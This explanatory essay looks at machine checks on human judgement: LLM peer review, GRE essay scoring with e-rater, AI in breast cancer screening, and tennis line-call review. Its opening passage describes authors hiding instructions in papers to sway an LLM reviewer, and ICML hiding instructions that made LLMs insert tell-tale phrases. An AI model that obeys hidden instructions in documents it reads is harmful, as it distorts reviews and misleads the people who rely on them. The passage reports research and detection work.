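Authors can try to manipulate a machine review by hiding instructions in a paper where human readers won't notice them. Zhu and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-mini. General requests for a favourable review had little effect, but instructions aimed at particular parts of the review form substantially changed the ratings and the weaknesses listed. More capable systems with better safeguards may be harder to manipulate.

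ICML's organisers used the same weakness to catch referees who broke the ban. In each paper covered by the ban, they hid an instruction telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. Staff then checked by hand any review that contained both phrases. Kim and colleagues report that this caught 398 referees who had also submitted papers, and that ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. Hidden text had therefore altered hundreds of real reviews, apparently without the referees noticing, and an author could exploit the same carelessness to get a kinder review.

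Authors have more to gain from manipulating a machine reviewer when they know that it will review every paper and that area chairs will read its reviews. Manipulating ICLR's agent would have achieved less. At best, an author might have got it to generate feedback to a referee claiming that the paper already answered a criticism, and the referee could have checked the passage.

Some respondents to Biswas and colleagues' survey worried that authors will tailor their papers to get good machine reviews. Screening papers for hidden text would not prevent this. If machine reviews reward extra experiments and undervalue new ideas, authors have a reason to add experiments that teach readers very little.

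## Essay scoring: a machine score used as a check and a machine score that counts

Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, runs the GRE, an exam that graduate schools use when choosing students. According to ETS, more than 655,000 people took it in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. Trained readers score the essays, and some are stricter or less consistent than others. A testing organisation with this many essays needs a fixed rule for what happens when two scores for the same essay differ.

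ETS also scores the essays with a program called *e-rater*, which calculates a weighted sum of features of the writing. Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, lists sentence variety, vocabulary and correct usage among these features. ETS can use the program's score in two ways. In *check scoring*, the program has an audit role: ETS compares its score with the reader's to decide whether a second person should read the essay. In *contributory scoring*, the program's score becomes part of the mark, so the marking is partially automated.

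### How the GRE and the TOEFL have used e-rater

ETS began checking GRE essays with e-rater in 2008, according to PowerScore, a test-preparation company. TakeruK (2013), a member of a forum for graduate applicants, quoted the procedure from ETS's website:

1. A trained reader scores the essay on a six-point scale.
2. e-rater scores the same essay.
3. If the two scores agree, the reader's score is the mark.
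4. If they differ by more than a set amount, a second reader scores the essay, and the mark is the average of the two human scores.

Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, give the set amount as 0.5 points.

Each flag in this design leads to a second reading, so nobody can ignore it, whereas Penda's clinicians could dismiss a red alert. If the second reader doesn't see the earlier scores, there is also no risk of over-reliance.

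In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued that the GRE, which still used machine scores only to check human scores, should combine the two instead. They compared six ways of calculating the mark, using six samples of essays.

It is unclear which design the GRE uses in 2026. ETS's 2026–27 leaflet, *Interpreting Your GRE Scores*, says that essays receive an e-rater score but not whether that score counts. Inspira Advantage, a consultancy, describes a contributory design in which ETS averages the human and machine scores if they agree closely and otherwise averages the scores of two human readers. This would fit the 2017 proposal, but a consultancy's website is weak evidence. An apparent copy of an ETS FAQ, posted on GMAT Club, says the scoring process would not change when ETS shortened the exam in 2023.

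The TOEFL is ETS's English test for non-native speakers. Traditionally, a person and a program have both scored every response, according to TOEFL Resources, an independent website. The site also quotes an ETS document that describes AI as doing most of the scoring while people review a sample. People would then check the machine, instead of the other way around. But the site later added that, according to unnamed sources, nothing had changed.

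### The same essay in both designs

Suppose a reader gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 3.2. A second reader, if there is one, also gives it a 4. The contributory design in this example takes a plain average of the scores but drops the machine's score after a disagreement, as Inspira Advantage describes. The GRE reports scores in half points.

| Permitted gap | Design | Human readings | Mark before rounding | Reported mark |
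|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Check | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | Contributory | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | Check | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | Contributory | 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The two designs differ only when the person and the program roughly agree. If they disagree by more than the permitted gap, two people determine the mark under both designs. When the mark is a plain average of the person's and the program's scores, the program can therefore move it by at most half the permitted gap before rounding. The half point lost in the last row is still substantial, because GRE writing marks average 3.46 with a standard deviation of 0.85.

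Check scoring also influences marks, because the program's score determines which essays get a second reader. With a permitted gap of 0.5, if the second reader had given the essay 3, the mark would have been 3.5. The program's 3.2 isn't part of that calculation, but if e-rater had given the essay 3.6, nobody would have read it again and the 4 would have stood.

Averaging in the second score also corrects only part of an error. If the essay deserved a 3, its final score is still half a point too high, even though the check worked as intended.

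### Choosing the permitted gap

A narrower gap finds more of the readers' errors but requires more readings. If a share q of essays goes to a second reader, each essay needs 1 + q human readings on average, compared with at least two when two people read every essay. At the 2012 volume of 1.3 million essays, sending 20% to a second reader would take 1.56 million readings instead of 2.6 million. PowerScore's figures imply that a reader spends about two and a half minutes on an essay, so this would save around 43,000 hours of reading a year.

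To choose how large a gap between the human and machine scores should trigger a second human reading, an organisation can test different gaps on old essays that two people have scored. For each gap, it counts the second readings required and measures how far the resulting marks differ from those based on two readers. It can then pick the widest gap that keeps this difference acceptable. Ramineni and colleagues studied agreement thresholds and e-rater's effect on actual marks before ETS adopted a threshold of 0.5.

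In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) investigated whether scoring with e-rater as a check could replace all-human scoring on the revised GRE, which ETS introduced in 2011. They first confirmed that the human readers were consistent enough to build a model from their scores. They then compared eight versions of e-rater for each of the exam's two types of essay. Some versions were tailored to a particular question, while a generic version could score answers to any question of that type. A further test on people who took the exam in spring 2012 supported using the generic version.

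In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased the program to simulate training it on a weaker group of test takers. The need for *adjudication*, an extra human judgement to settle a disagreement, rose by 5% to 8%. If those are percentages of all essays, that would be 65,000 to 104,000 more readings a year at the 2012 volume. Yet the final marks agreed better with all-human scoring.

This odd result comes from the design. A biased program disagrees with readers more often, so more essays are marked by two people, as they would be under all-human scoring. A program that produced random numbers would send most essays to a second reader, so it could also agree very closely with all-human scoring while saving very little work. Agreement with all-human scoring is therefore a poor measure of a checking program unless the share of essays that got a second reader is also reported.

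### The case for letting the machine's score count

When a reader gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 4.4, check scoring ignores the 0.4 difference. That difference may contain information, since the reader could have been slightly too strict.

To see when averaging helps, suppose that the reader and the program are each right on average. Let h and m be the standard deviations of their errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. Ignoring essays that go to a second reader, the variance of the error is:

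- with the reader's score alone: h²
- with the average of the two scores: (h² + m² + 2ρhm) / 4

Averaging the program's score with the reader's is more accurate than using the reader's score alone when m² + 2ρhm < 3h², where h and m are the standard deviations of the reader's and the program's errors and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the program's can be up to 1.73 times as large as the reader's and averaging will still improve the mark. If the program is as accurate as the reader and the correlation is 0.5, averaging cuts the error variance by a quarter. If the program and the reader always make the same errors, averaging doesn't improve accuracy.

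This is a good argument for contributory scoring, and it has a parallel in breast screening, where a machine can replace one of two human readings. But it depends on the program being right on average for every group, and a program can be right on average overall while scoring one group too high and another too low.

### When the program scores one group differently

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared average human and e-rater scores by gender, ethnicity and country of origin, and found them almost identical for most groups. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined some groups whose average human and e-rater scores differed notably on an older version of the GRE. They report that check scoring, which limits the permitted gap between the two scores, prevented these differences from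 harming anyone's mark.

A difference between the program's scores and the readers' scores doesn't show which are wrong. Ramineni and Williamson found that readers seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A reader might, for example, give no more than 3 to any essay that doesn't address the question. In a weighted sum, varied sentences and a wide vocabulary can make up for that failure. A group whose essays combine polished language with weak answers would get higher scores from the program than from people.

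An invented example shows how much such a difference would affect the marks. Two groups each write 100 essays that all deserve a 4. In both groups, the first reader gives 20 essays a 3, 60 a 4 and 20 a 5, and any second reader gives a 4. The program gives every essay in group A a 4.0 and every essay in group B a 4.4.

| Permitted gap | Design | Average mark, group A | Average mark, group B | Second readings, A and B |
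|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Check | 4.00 | 4.00 | 40 and 40 |
| 0.5 | Contributory | 4.00 | 4.12 | 40 and 40 |
| 0.75 | Check | 4.00 | 4.10 | 40 and 20 |
| 0.75 | Contributory | 4.00 | 4.16 | 40 and 20 |

With the narrow gap, the check keeps the program's bias out of the marks entirely, which fits what Ramineni and Williamson report. When the machine score counts towards the mark, 0.12 of the 0.4 points of bias remain in the marks.

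With the wider gap, even the check favours group B. The program's 4.4 is still far enough from a 3 to trigger a second reading, so overly harsh scores get corrected, but it is now close enough to a 5 that overly generous scores stand. The group comes out ahead even though everyone's mark is based only on human scores. An organisation that uses a check should therefore compare different groups' final marks, how often each group gets a second reading, and in which direction the marks move.

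A difference between machine and human scores is much easier to fix if it affects everyone equally. The Hechinger Report describes a test in which ETS had GPT-4o, the model behind Penda's tool, score essays that American students had written between 2015 and 2019. It scored them almost a point lower than expert readers did. Adding a point to every score would bring the averages into line. ETS could hardly correct a difference specific to one ethnic group by subtracting 0.4 points from everyone in that group.

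### Finding strict and lenient readers

Comparing scores can also reveal patterns that no single essay shows. A reader who scores 0.3 points below e-rater on average across 2,000 randomly assigned essays is probably strict, even if few individual gaps exceed 0.5. ETS could retrain that reader or adjust how it assigns essays. The European Union's AI Act gives a similar example of a system that checks whether a teacher's grading departs from the usual pattern.

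The program also needs monitoring. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (2014) proposes methods for monitoring both human and automated scoring, and notes that much was still unknown about how automated scoring performs in regular use. If the gap between readers' scores and e-rater's grows over several years, the readers may have become stricter, but test takers may also have learned to write in a way that raises their e-rater scores.

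### Errors that the reader and the program share

A fluent, well-organised essay can have an argument that makes no sense. A tired reader might give it a 5 because it reads well, and e-rater might give it a 5 because its sentences are varied and correct. The scores agree, so nobody else reads the essay, and its final mark is 5 whether e-rater's score is only a check or counts towards the mark. A second human reader might have noticed the problem, and an organisation loses that protection when it replaces the second reader with a program.

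Such errors limit the check's recall. If readers misjudge 100 essays and the program makes the same mistake on 30 of them, it can flag at most 70, whatever gap ETS chooses. A more accurate program would help only if it shared fewer of the readers' errors.

A program trained on human scores can end up making the same errors as the readers. If most readers give too much credit for length, the program will probably learn to do so too, and the check will then flag the few readers who don't.

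Separate checks can catch some of what the comparison misses. ETS says e-rater can flag essays that are off-topic or otherwise unusual. Agreement between two scores also doesn't show who wrote the essay. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, trained analysts review all essays using software that detects similar text, and content experts review them too. *AI-generated Essays* (2024), in which both readers and e-rater scored language models' answers to GRE questions, also treats detecting such answers and scoring them as separate problems.

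According to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), the exam went from two essays to one in September 2023. Errors shared by a reader and e-rater now affect the mark more. If both overrate an essay by a point, the mark rises by a full point, rather than by half a point as it did when two essays were averaged.

As with the parole decisions, ETS could estimate how many shared errors remain by checking a random sample of the essays on which the scores agreed. A second reading of 5,000 such essays would take about 200 hours.

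## Breast cancer screening: an extra reader, a safety net, or a replacement for one radiologist

The GRE uses a second reader only when the first reader's score differs from the machine's. Breast screening programmes in Europe usually use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether she needs further tests. If they disagree, another radiologist or a consensus meeting decides whether to call her back. Most of the women called back do not have cancer.

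The second reading takes a lot of work for the few extra cancers it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and even two of them miss cancers. Some of the missed cancers are diagnosed between screenings. These *interval cancers* generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In retrospective studies, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

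Programmes have tried software before. Older tools marked suspicious areas on the image, but according to Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, they led to more callbacks, more biopsies and slower reading without finding more cancers. Newer systems learn from large collections of past mammograms, and programmes have tried them in four positions:

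- An *extra reader* looks at scans that the radiologists have already cleared, and sends suspicious ones to another radiologist.
- A *safety net* alerts a radiologist who has just called a suspicious scan normal.
- A *triage tool* decides which scans get one human reader and which get two.
- A *replacement* does the second reading itself.

The extra reader and the safety net have an audit role because they can only prompt a person to look again. Triage is partial automation because the software's score determines how many people read a scan. Replacement is harder to classify, but it is better described as partial automation because the programme requires two readings and the machine supplies one of them without a person. The machine could also be said to check the remaining radiologist, much as e-rater checks an essay reader.

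### Hungary: a second look at scans that two radiologists had cleared

Ng and colleagues describe a programme at four sites of MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening institution. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the output of Mia, a machine-learning system, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Mia then examined the scans. If it found a scan suspicious but the radiologists had decided against a callback, another experienced radiologist reviewed the scan with the suspicious areas highlighted and made the final decision.

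The programme began with pilots in 2021 and went into routine use in July 2022. Between then and the end of January 2023, it covered 15,953 women. The radiologists found 238 cancers by themselves. The software flagged 1,186 of the scans they had cleared, and the additional reviewers called back 48 of the women whose scans were flagged, 11 of whom had cancer.

The precision of the flags was therefore only about 1%, much lower than that of Insight's flags on disability decisions. Reviewers dismissed 96% of them and needed 108 readings to find each additional cancer. That is still far fewer than the 2,300 readings per cancer for a routine second reader, but the comparison is rough because the Hungarian radiologists found about 15 cancers per 1,000 women, three times the rate in Sweden.

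Ng and colleagues calculated what a stricter setting of the programme would have done with the same scans. It would have raised 457 flags instead of 1,186 and cut the additional callbacks from 48 to 24, while still finding 10 of the 11 cancers.

Reviewers behaved differently in the pilots than in routine use. In the earliest pilot, a single senior radiologist reviewed 396 flags and called back six women, all of whom had cancer. In routine use, only 23% of the women called back had it. One possible reason is that the women in the pilots had already heard that their scans were clear, and a radiologist might want to be very sure before reversing that news. In routine use, the programme waited for the additional review before telling anyone the result.

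The same women went through both procedures, so differences between groups can't have affected the comparison. But it assumes that the two original radiologists read as carefully as they would have without the software. If they relaxed because they knew it would catch their mistakes, they would otherwise have found some of the 11 cancers themselves. The follow-up, at two to nine months, was also too short to show how many of the dismissed flags were right. Ng worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes Mia.

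### Germany: an alert after the reading and a tag before it

In the PRAIM study, radiologists at 12 German sites could read scans in a viewer with two AI features. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read in this viewer with 201,079 whose scans both radiologists read without it. Vara, which makes the system, took part in the research.

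With one feature, the safety net, the radiologist first read the scan without help. If she called it normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider. An alert like this interrupts only when the radiologist and the software disagree, unlike the checks in Penda's clinics, which ran after each field.

| Safety net in PRAIM | Number | Per 1,000 women |
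|---|---|---|
| Scans rated highly suspicious | 3,959 | 15.2 |
| Alerts shown, because the radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 | 4.1 |
| Women called back | 541 | 2.1 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 0.8 |

About one in 11 of the German software's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 108 flags in Hungary. The German software was set to raise alerts on far fewer scans. Its task was also easier, because it could catch cancers that only one radiologist had missed, while the Hungarian system looked for cancers that two radiologists had missed.

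This is also a reason to doubt Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. In each case, the other radiologist read the same scan and might have marked it as suspicious, which would have sent it to a consensus conference anyway. So the safety net caught at most 204 cancers that double reading would have missed.

The other feature worked in the opposite direction, tagging scans as normal before anyone opened them if they looked very unlikely to show cancer. The software tagged 59% of scans in the AI group. Radiologists still read the tagged scans, so the tag didn't decide the result, but they read them faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for scans without a tag or an alert.

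Radiologists called back 1,905 women whose scans had the tag and found 20 cancers among them, or one for every 95 callbacks, compared with one for every seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened under partial automation, with nobody reading the tagged scans. Those 20 cancers would have been missed, and human readings would have fallen by 57%. Compared with screening without AI, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% they estimated for the system as radiologists actually used it, and callbacks would have been 15% lower.

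The 17.6% figure depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the tag in their worklist. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the others, partly because that software had better tools for difficult cases. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans.

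| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Callbacks, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Callbacks, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment gives most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether they had the tag. It more than doubles the difference in cancers and turns a clear increase in callbacks into a slight decrease. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks on the method, including one with a fake intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

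### Sweden: one reader for most women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was such a trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI:

1. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. Examinations with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two.
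3. The radiologist could see the score before reading. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading.
4. The radiologist decided whether to call the woman back or send the case to a consensus meeting. For the riskiest 1%, the instruction was to call her back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

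Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They called back 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without it, but false alarms rose only from 765 to 772, so nearly all the additional callbacks were justified. Human readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save nearly 1,000 hours.

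Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for women, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and treating those cancers is harmful. Interval cancers are a more useful measure, since they are the ones that screening missed and that later became apparent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The trial therefore shows that removing most second readings didn't make screening much worse by this measure, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

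Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Much of the rise comes from the additional cancers found at screening, so it is not necessarily stronger evidence than the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
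| Interval cancers, approximate | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

If AI had prevented no interval cancers, the share would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Random assignment should also have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the AI group's 65 additional cancers must be ones that would not otherwise have surfaced within two years. Some will be dangerous cancers that doctors found early, and others may be harmless.

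Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging but not conclusive. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer advanced ones in the next screening round.

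### Stockholm: a machine as the second reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested whether an AI system could replace one radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and the AI system assess each woman's scans without seeing each other's results. If any of the three flagged a scan, the case went to a consensus discussion, so the researchers could work out what each pair of readers would have found.

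One radiologist and the machine would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field. Eisemann and colleagues report 4% fewer callbacks with the machine.

Both radiologists read every scan during the study, so neither worked under the arrangement it was meant to evaluate, in which AI replaces one of them. A radiologist who knows she is the only human reader might be more careful, or might trust the machine to catch what she misses. The hospital has since made the change, and Karolinska Institutet (2023), the university behind the study, reports that a radiologist supported by AI has assessed the hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, a trade-press article on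 conference results, reports that cancer detection rose and callbacks fell after the change. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the original study.

Replacing one of two readers saves less than half the work, because people have to settle the disagreements. In an earlier study cited by Ng and colleagues, using the Hungarian system as a second reader reduced human workload by 30% to 45% but sent more cases to arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the use of a Google system on British scans and estimated that it would cut reading time by 32%.

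The people who settle these disagreements can also overrule the machine when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study in which 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two British screening centres, using old scans of women whose later health was known. Arbitration removed many of the machine's false alarms, but the arbitrators also rejected its flags on some women who were later diagnosed with cancer, either between screenings or at the next one.

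### Cancers, callbacks and readings per 1,000 women

The next table compares the designs. Each cell gives the figure without AI and then with it. The reading counts exclude readings needed to settle ordinary disagreements between readers, so the reduction in MASAI looks slightly larger than the published 44%.

| Design | Cancers found | Callbacks | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader (Hungary, routine use) | 14.9 → 15.6 | 77 → 80 | 2,000 → 2,074 |
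| Safety net and normal tag (PRAIM, adjusted) | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 2,000 → 2,000 |
| Tagged scans not read (PRAIM, hypothetical) | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 32.6 | 2,000 → about 870 |
| Triage, scores and marks (MASAI) | 5.0 → 6.4 | 19.4 → 20.9 | 2,000 → 1,079 |
| Replacement (ScreenTrustCAD) | 4.5 → 4.7 | 4% fewer | 2,000 → 1,000 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the populations and the readers differed. For example, a programme that calls back 77 women in every 1,000 leaves different cancers undetected than one that calls back 19.

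The Hungarian design can't reduce the number of readings, because the software runs only after two radiologists have read each scan. The total is 2,000 plus one for each flag, even if the software flags only missed cancers. But as long as the two radiologists don't change how they read, the software can only add callbacks, so it can't cause anyone to miss a cancer they would have found without it.

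With triage, every scan gets one reading and some get a second. In MASAI, 79 of every 1,000 scans went to a second reader, for a total of 1,079 readings. Removing second readings can't find more cancers, so the additional detections presumably came from the scores and the marks. The trial tested triage, scores and marks together, so it can't separate their effects. A programme could also use the marks and keep both readers. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of 11,998 women that did this. It found more cancers than in an earlier comparison group but saved no readings.

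Triage has no such guarantee. Only one radiologist read the scans of about 92% of the women in MASAI's AI group. If single reading of everybody would lose 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, it would have lost about 23 in a group of this size. But among the first 80,000 participants, only 15% of the cancers found in the AI group were in scans read by one person. If the missed cancers were distributed in the same way, triage lost about three or four, far fewer than the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group. The real number could be higher, since a single radiologist may also be likely to miss the cancers that the software scores as low-risk.

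The losses could also fall on women with particular types of cancer, even if the total number of cancers found rises. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it, 31 compared with 40, although they found more of most other types. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference is small enough to be chance, and an earlier study didn't find that software gives these cancers low scores.

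A programme can both reduce its readers' work and check their decisions. Triage in MASAI saved 921 readings per 1,000 women, while the Hungarian extra reader added 74. A programme could therefore use triage, then use a separate system to check the scans that its single readers cleared, and keep more than 90% of the saving. Ng and colleagues similarly suggest combining an extra reader with a machine as second reader. Two different systems would be better, because software that scores a cancer as low-risk at the start is unlikely to flag it at the end.

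### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

All of these results depend on radiologists ignoring the software when it is wrong. Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions show that they often don't. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

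These figures compare ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans alone. Some of the gap reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. The radiologists also had a reason to trust the system, because its suggestions in the opening cases were all correct. Even so, experienced radiologists followed its wrong suggestions about half the time, so it can't be treated as a second opinion that they weigh independently.

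A later simulation found a smaller effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainee radiologists recommended the right next step in 84% of cases when the AI estimate was correct and in 67% when it was wrong.

Over-reliance can also make radiologists too relaxed. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists double-read scans from a group of women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. With AI, they took 38% less time and cleared more of the healthy women, but the share of cancers they caught fell by 7%, possibly because they felt reassured by the software and stopped looking sooner.

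PRAIM found weak evidence of the same thing in real screening. Among scans that the software tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have led some radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have seen. But the cancer counts are very small and the groups weren't random. Radiologists in the AI group also called back slightly more of the women with tagged scans, which would be surprising if they had stopped looking carefully.

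### Whether it helps to let the radiologist judge first

A radiologist who sees the machine's opinion before forming her own can anchor on it. Eisemann and colleagues argue that PRAIM's safety net limits this by appearing only after she has called a scan normal. Their figures are consistent with that argument, since radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts. But they didn't test it, because no group of radiologists saw the same alerts before reading the scans.

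Because the alert appears only after a radiologist has called a scan normal, it can't lead her to dismiss a cancer she has already noticed, but it can still lead to an unnecessary callback. Of the 541 women called back after an accepted alert, 337 had no cancer, or 1.3 per 1,000 women screened. Consensus conferences limited these callbacks, as only half of the accepted alerts resulted in one.

In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists saw the risk scores from the start, because Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Radiologists should look harder at a scan when they know it belongs to a group in which one woman in 14 has cancer than when the figure is one in 1,000. The false-alarm rate didn't rise, and radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to call them back unless the finding was obviously false. Showing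 the output first evidently doesn't always produce the blind agreement that Dratsch and colleagues found. But most of the trial's radiologists were very experienced, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow as people come to believe the software is safe.

Judging before seeing the machine's advice doesn't remove its influence over time, either. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw advice came to imitate the program even though they judged first. A radiologist who has worked with a safety net for a year may read less carefully from the start. She may also become too attached to her first answer. The arbitrators in the British study rejected some correct findings, and some of the 1,156 alerts that German radiologists dismissed may have been cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for these missed cancers after two to three years.

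Showing the output afterwards is therefore a sensible default for a check, mainly because of the harm it rules out, but none of these studies measures how much it reduces over-reliance. A screening programme with a safety net could measure this by randomising, for each scan, whether the radiologist sees the software's assessment before or after her own reading. Cancers the software missed would be the most informative cases, but they are rare, so researchers would probably have to add old scans with known outcomes to the radiologists' ordinary work.

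## Tennis and baseball officials: machine review on request and full automation

From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge an umpire's line call and get a ruling from Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with cameras. Since 2026, players in Major League Baseball (MLB) have been able to challenge an umpire's call on a pitch in much the same way. These systems are a borderline case of the audit role. They check a call only after an official has made it and a player has objected, but their ruling is binding, so officials have the final say only on calls that nobody challenges.

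How far these are machine-learning systems is also debatable. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) say in *Human Responses to AI Oversight* that Hawk-Eye uses machine learning to predict from a ball's path and spin whether it landed in or out. Baseball's version uses 12 high-speed cameras and computer vision, according to Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) in *Inside Baseball*. Any learning goes into locating the ball. The last step only compares the ball's position with a line or a box, whereas the parole models had to learn from past decisions or later arrests.

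Both sports have also tried full automation, in which the system makes every call. Tennis has largely adopted it, while MLB tested it and chose a challenge system instead.

### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye review

In the matches that Almog and colleagues studied, up to nine line umpires judged whether balls landed in or out, and a chair umpire could overrule them. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye upheld the call. A large screen showed the ruling to the whole stadium.

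The researchers compared 109 men's singles matches at seven tournaments without review and 589 matches at 28 tournaments with it, played between 2005 and 2008. Hawk-Eye had been recording matches for television before players could challenge calls, so the researchers knew where the ball landed in both sets of matches. They had to infer the umpires' calls. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, the umpires must have wrongly called it in. To recover calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned, the researchers matched 2,038 challenges to the points on which players made them and tested the matching method against video of 43 matches.

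This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The pool of umpires, their training and their positions on court stayed the same, which rules out some other explanations. Clay-court tournaments, which didn't adopt review, make a poor control group because players there could already ask the chair umpire to inspect the ball's mark.

Before review was introduced, umpires miscalled about 0.6% of all bounces and about 13.9% of those within 100 mm of a line. With review, the error rate on these close balls fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

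A larger change appeared on balls within 20 mm of a line. The table combines the study's estimates with error rates calculated from its published figures. The last column assumes that players challenged wrong calls on these balls as often as on all balls within 100 mm.

| Wrong calls per 100 balls within 20 mm of a line | Before review | With review, umpires' call | With review, after challenges |
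|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpires called it in | 25 | 34 | about 20 |
| Ball was in, umpires called it out | 40 | 36 | about 20 |

Umpires called more of the closest balls "in", so they made fewer mistakes on balls that were in and more on balls that were out. Their first calls on these balls got slightly worse overall, but fewer mistakes went uncorrected than before because players could challenge them. A study would have to examine both the first calls and the final calls to detect both changes.

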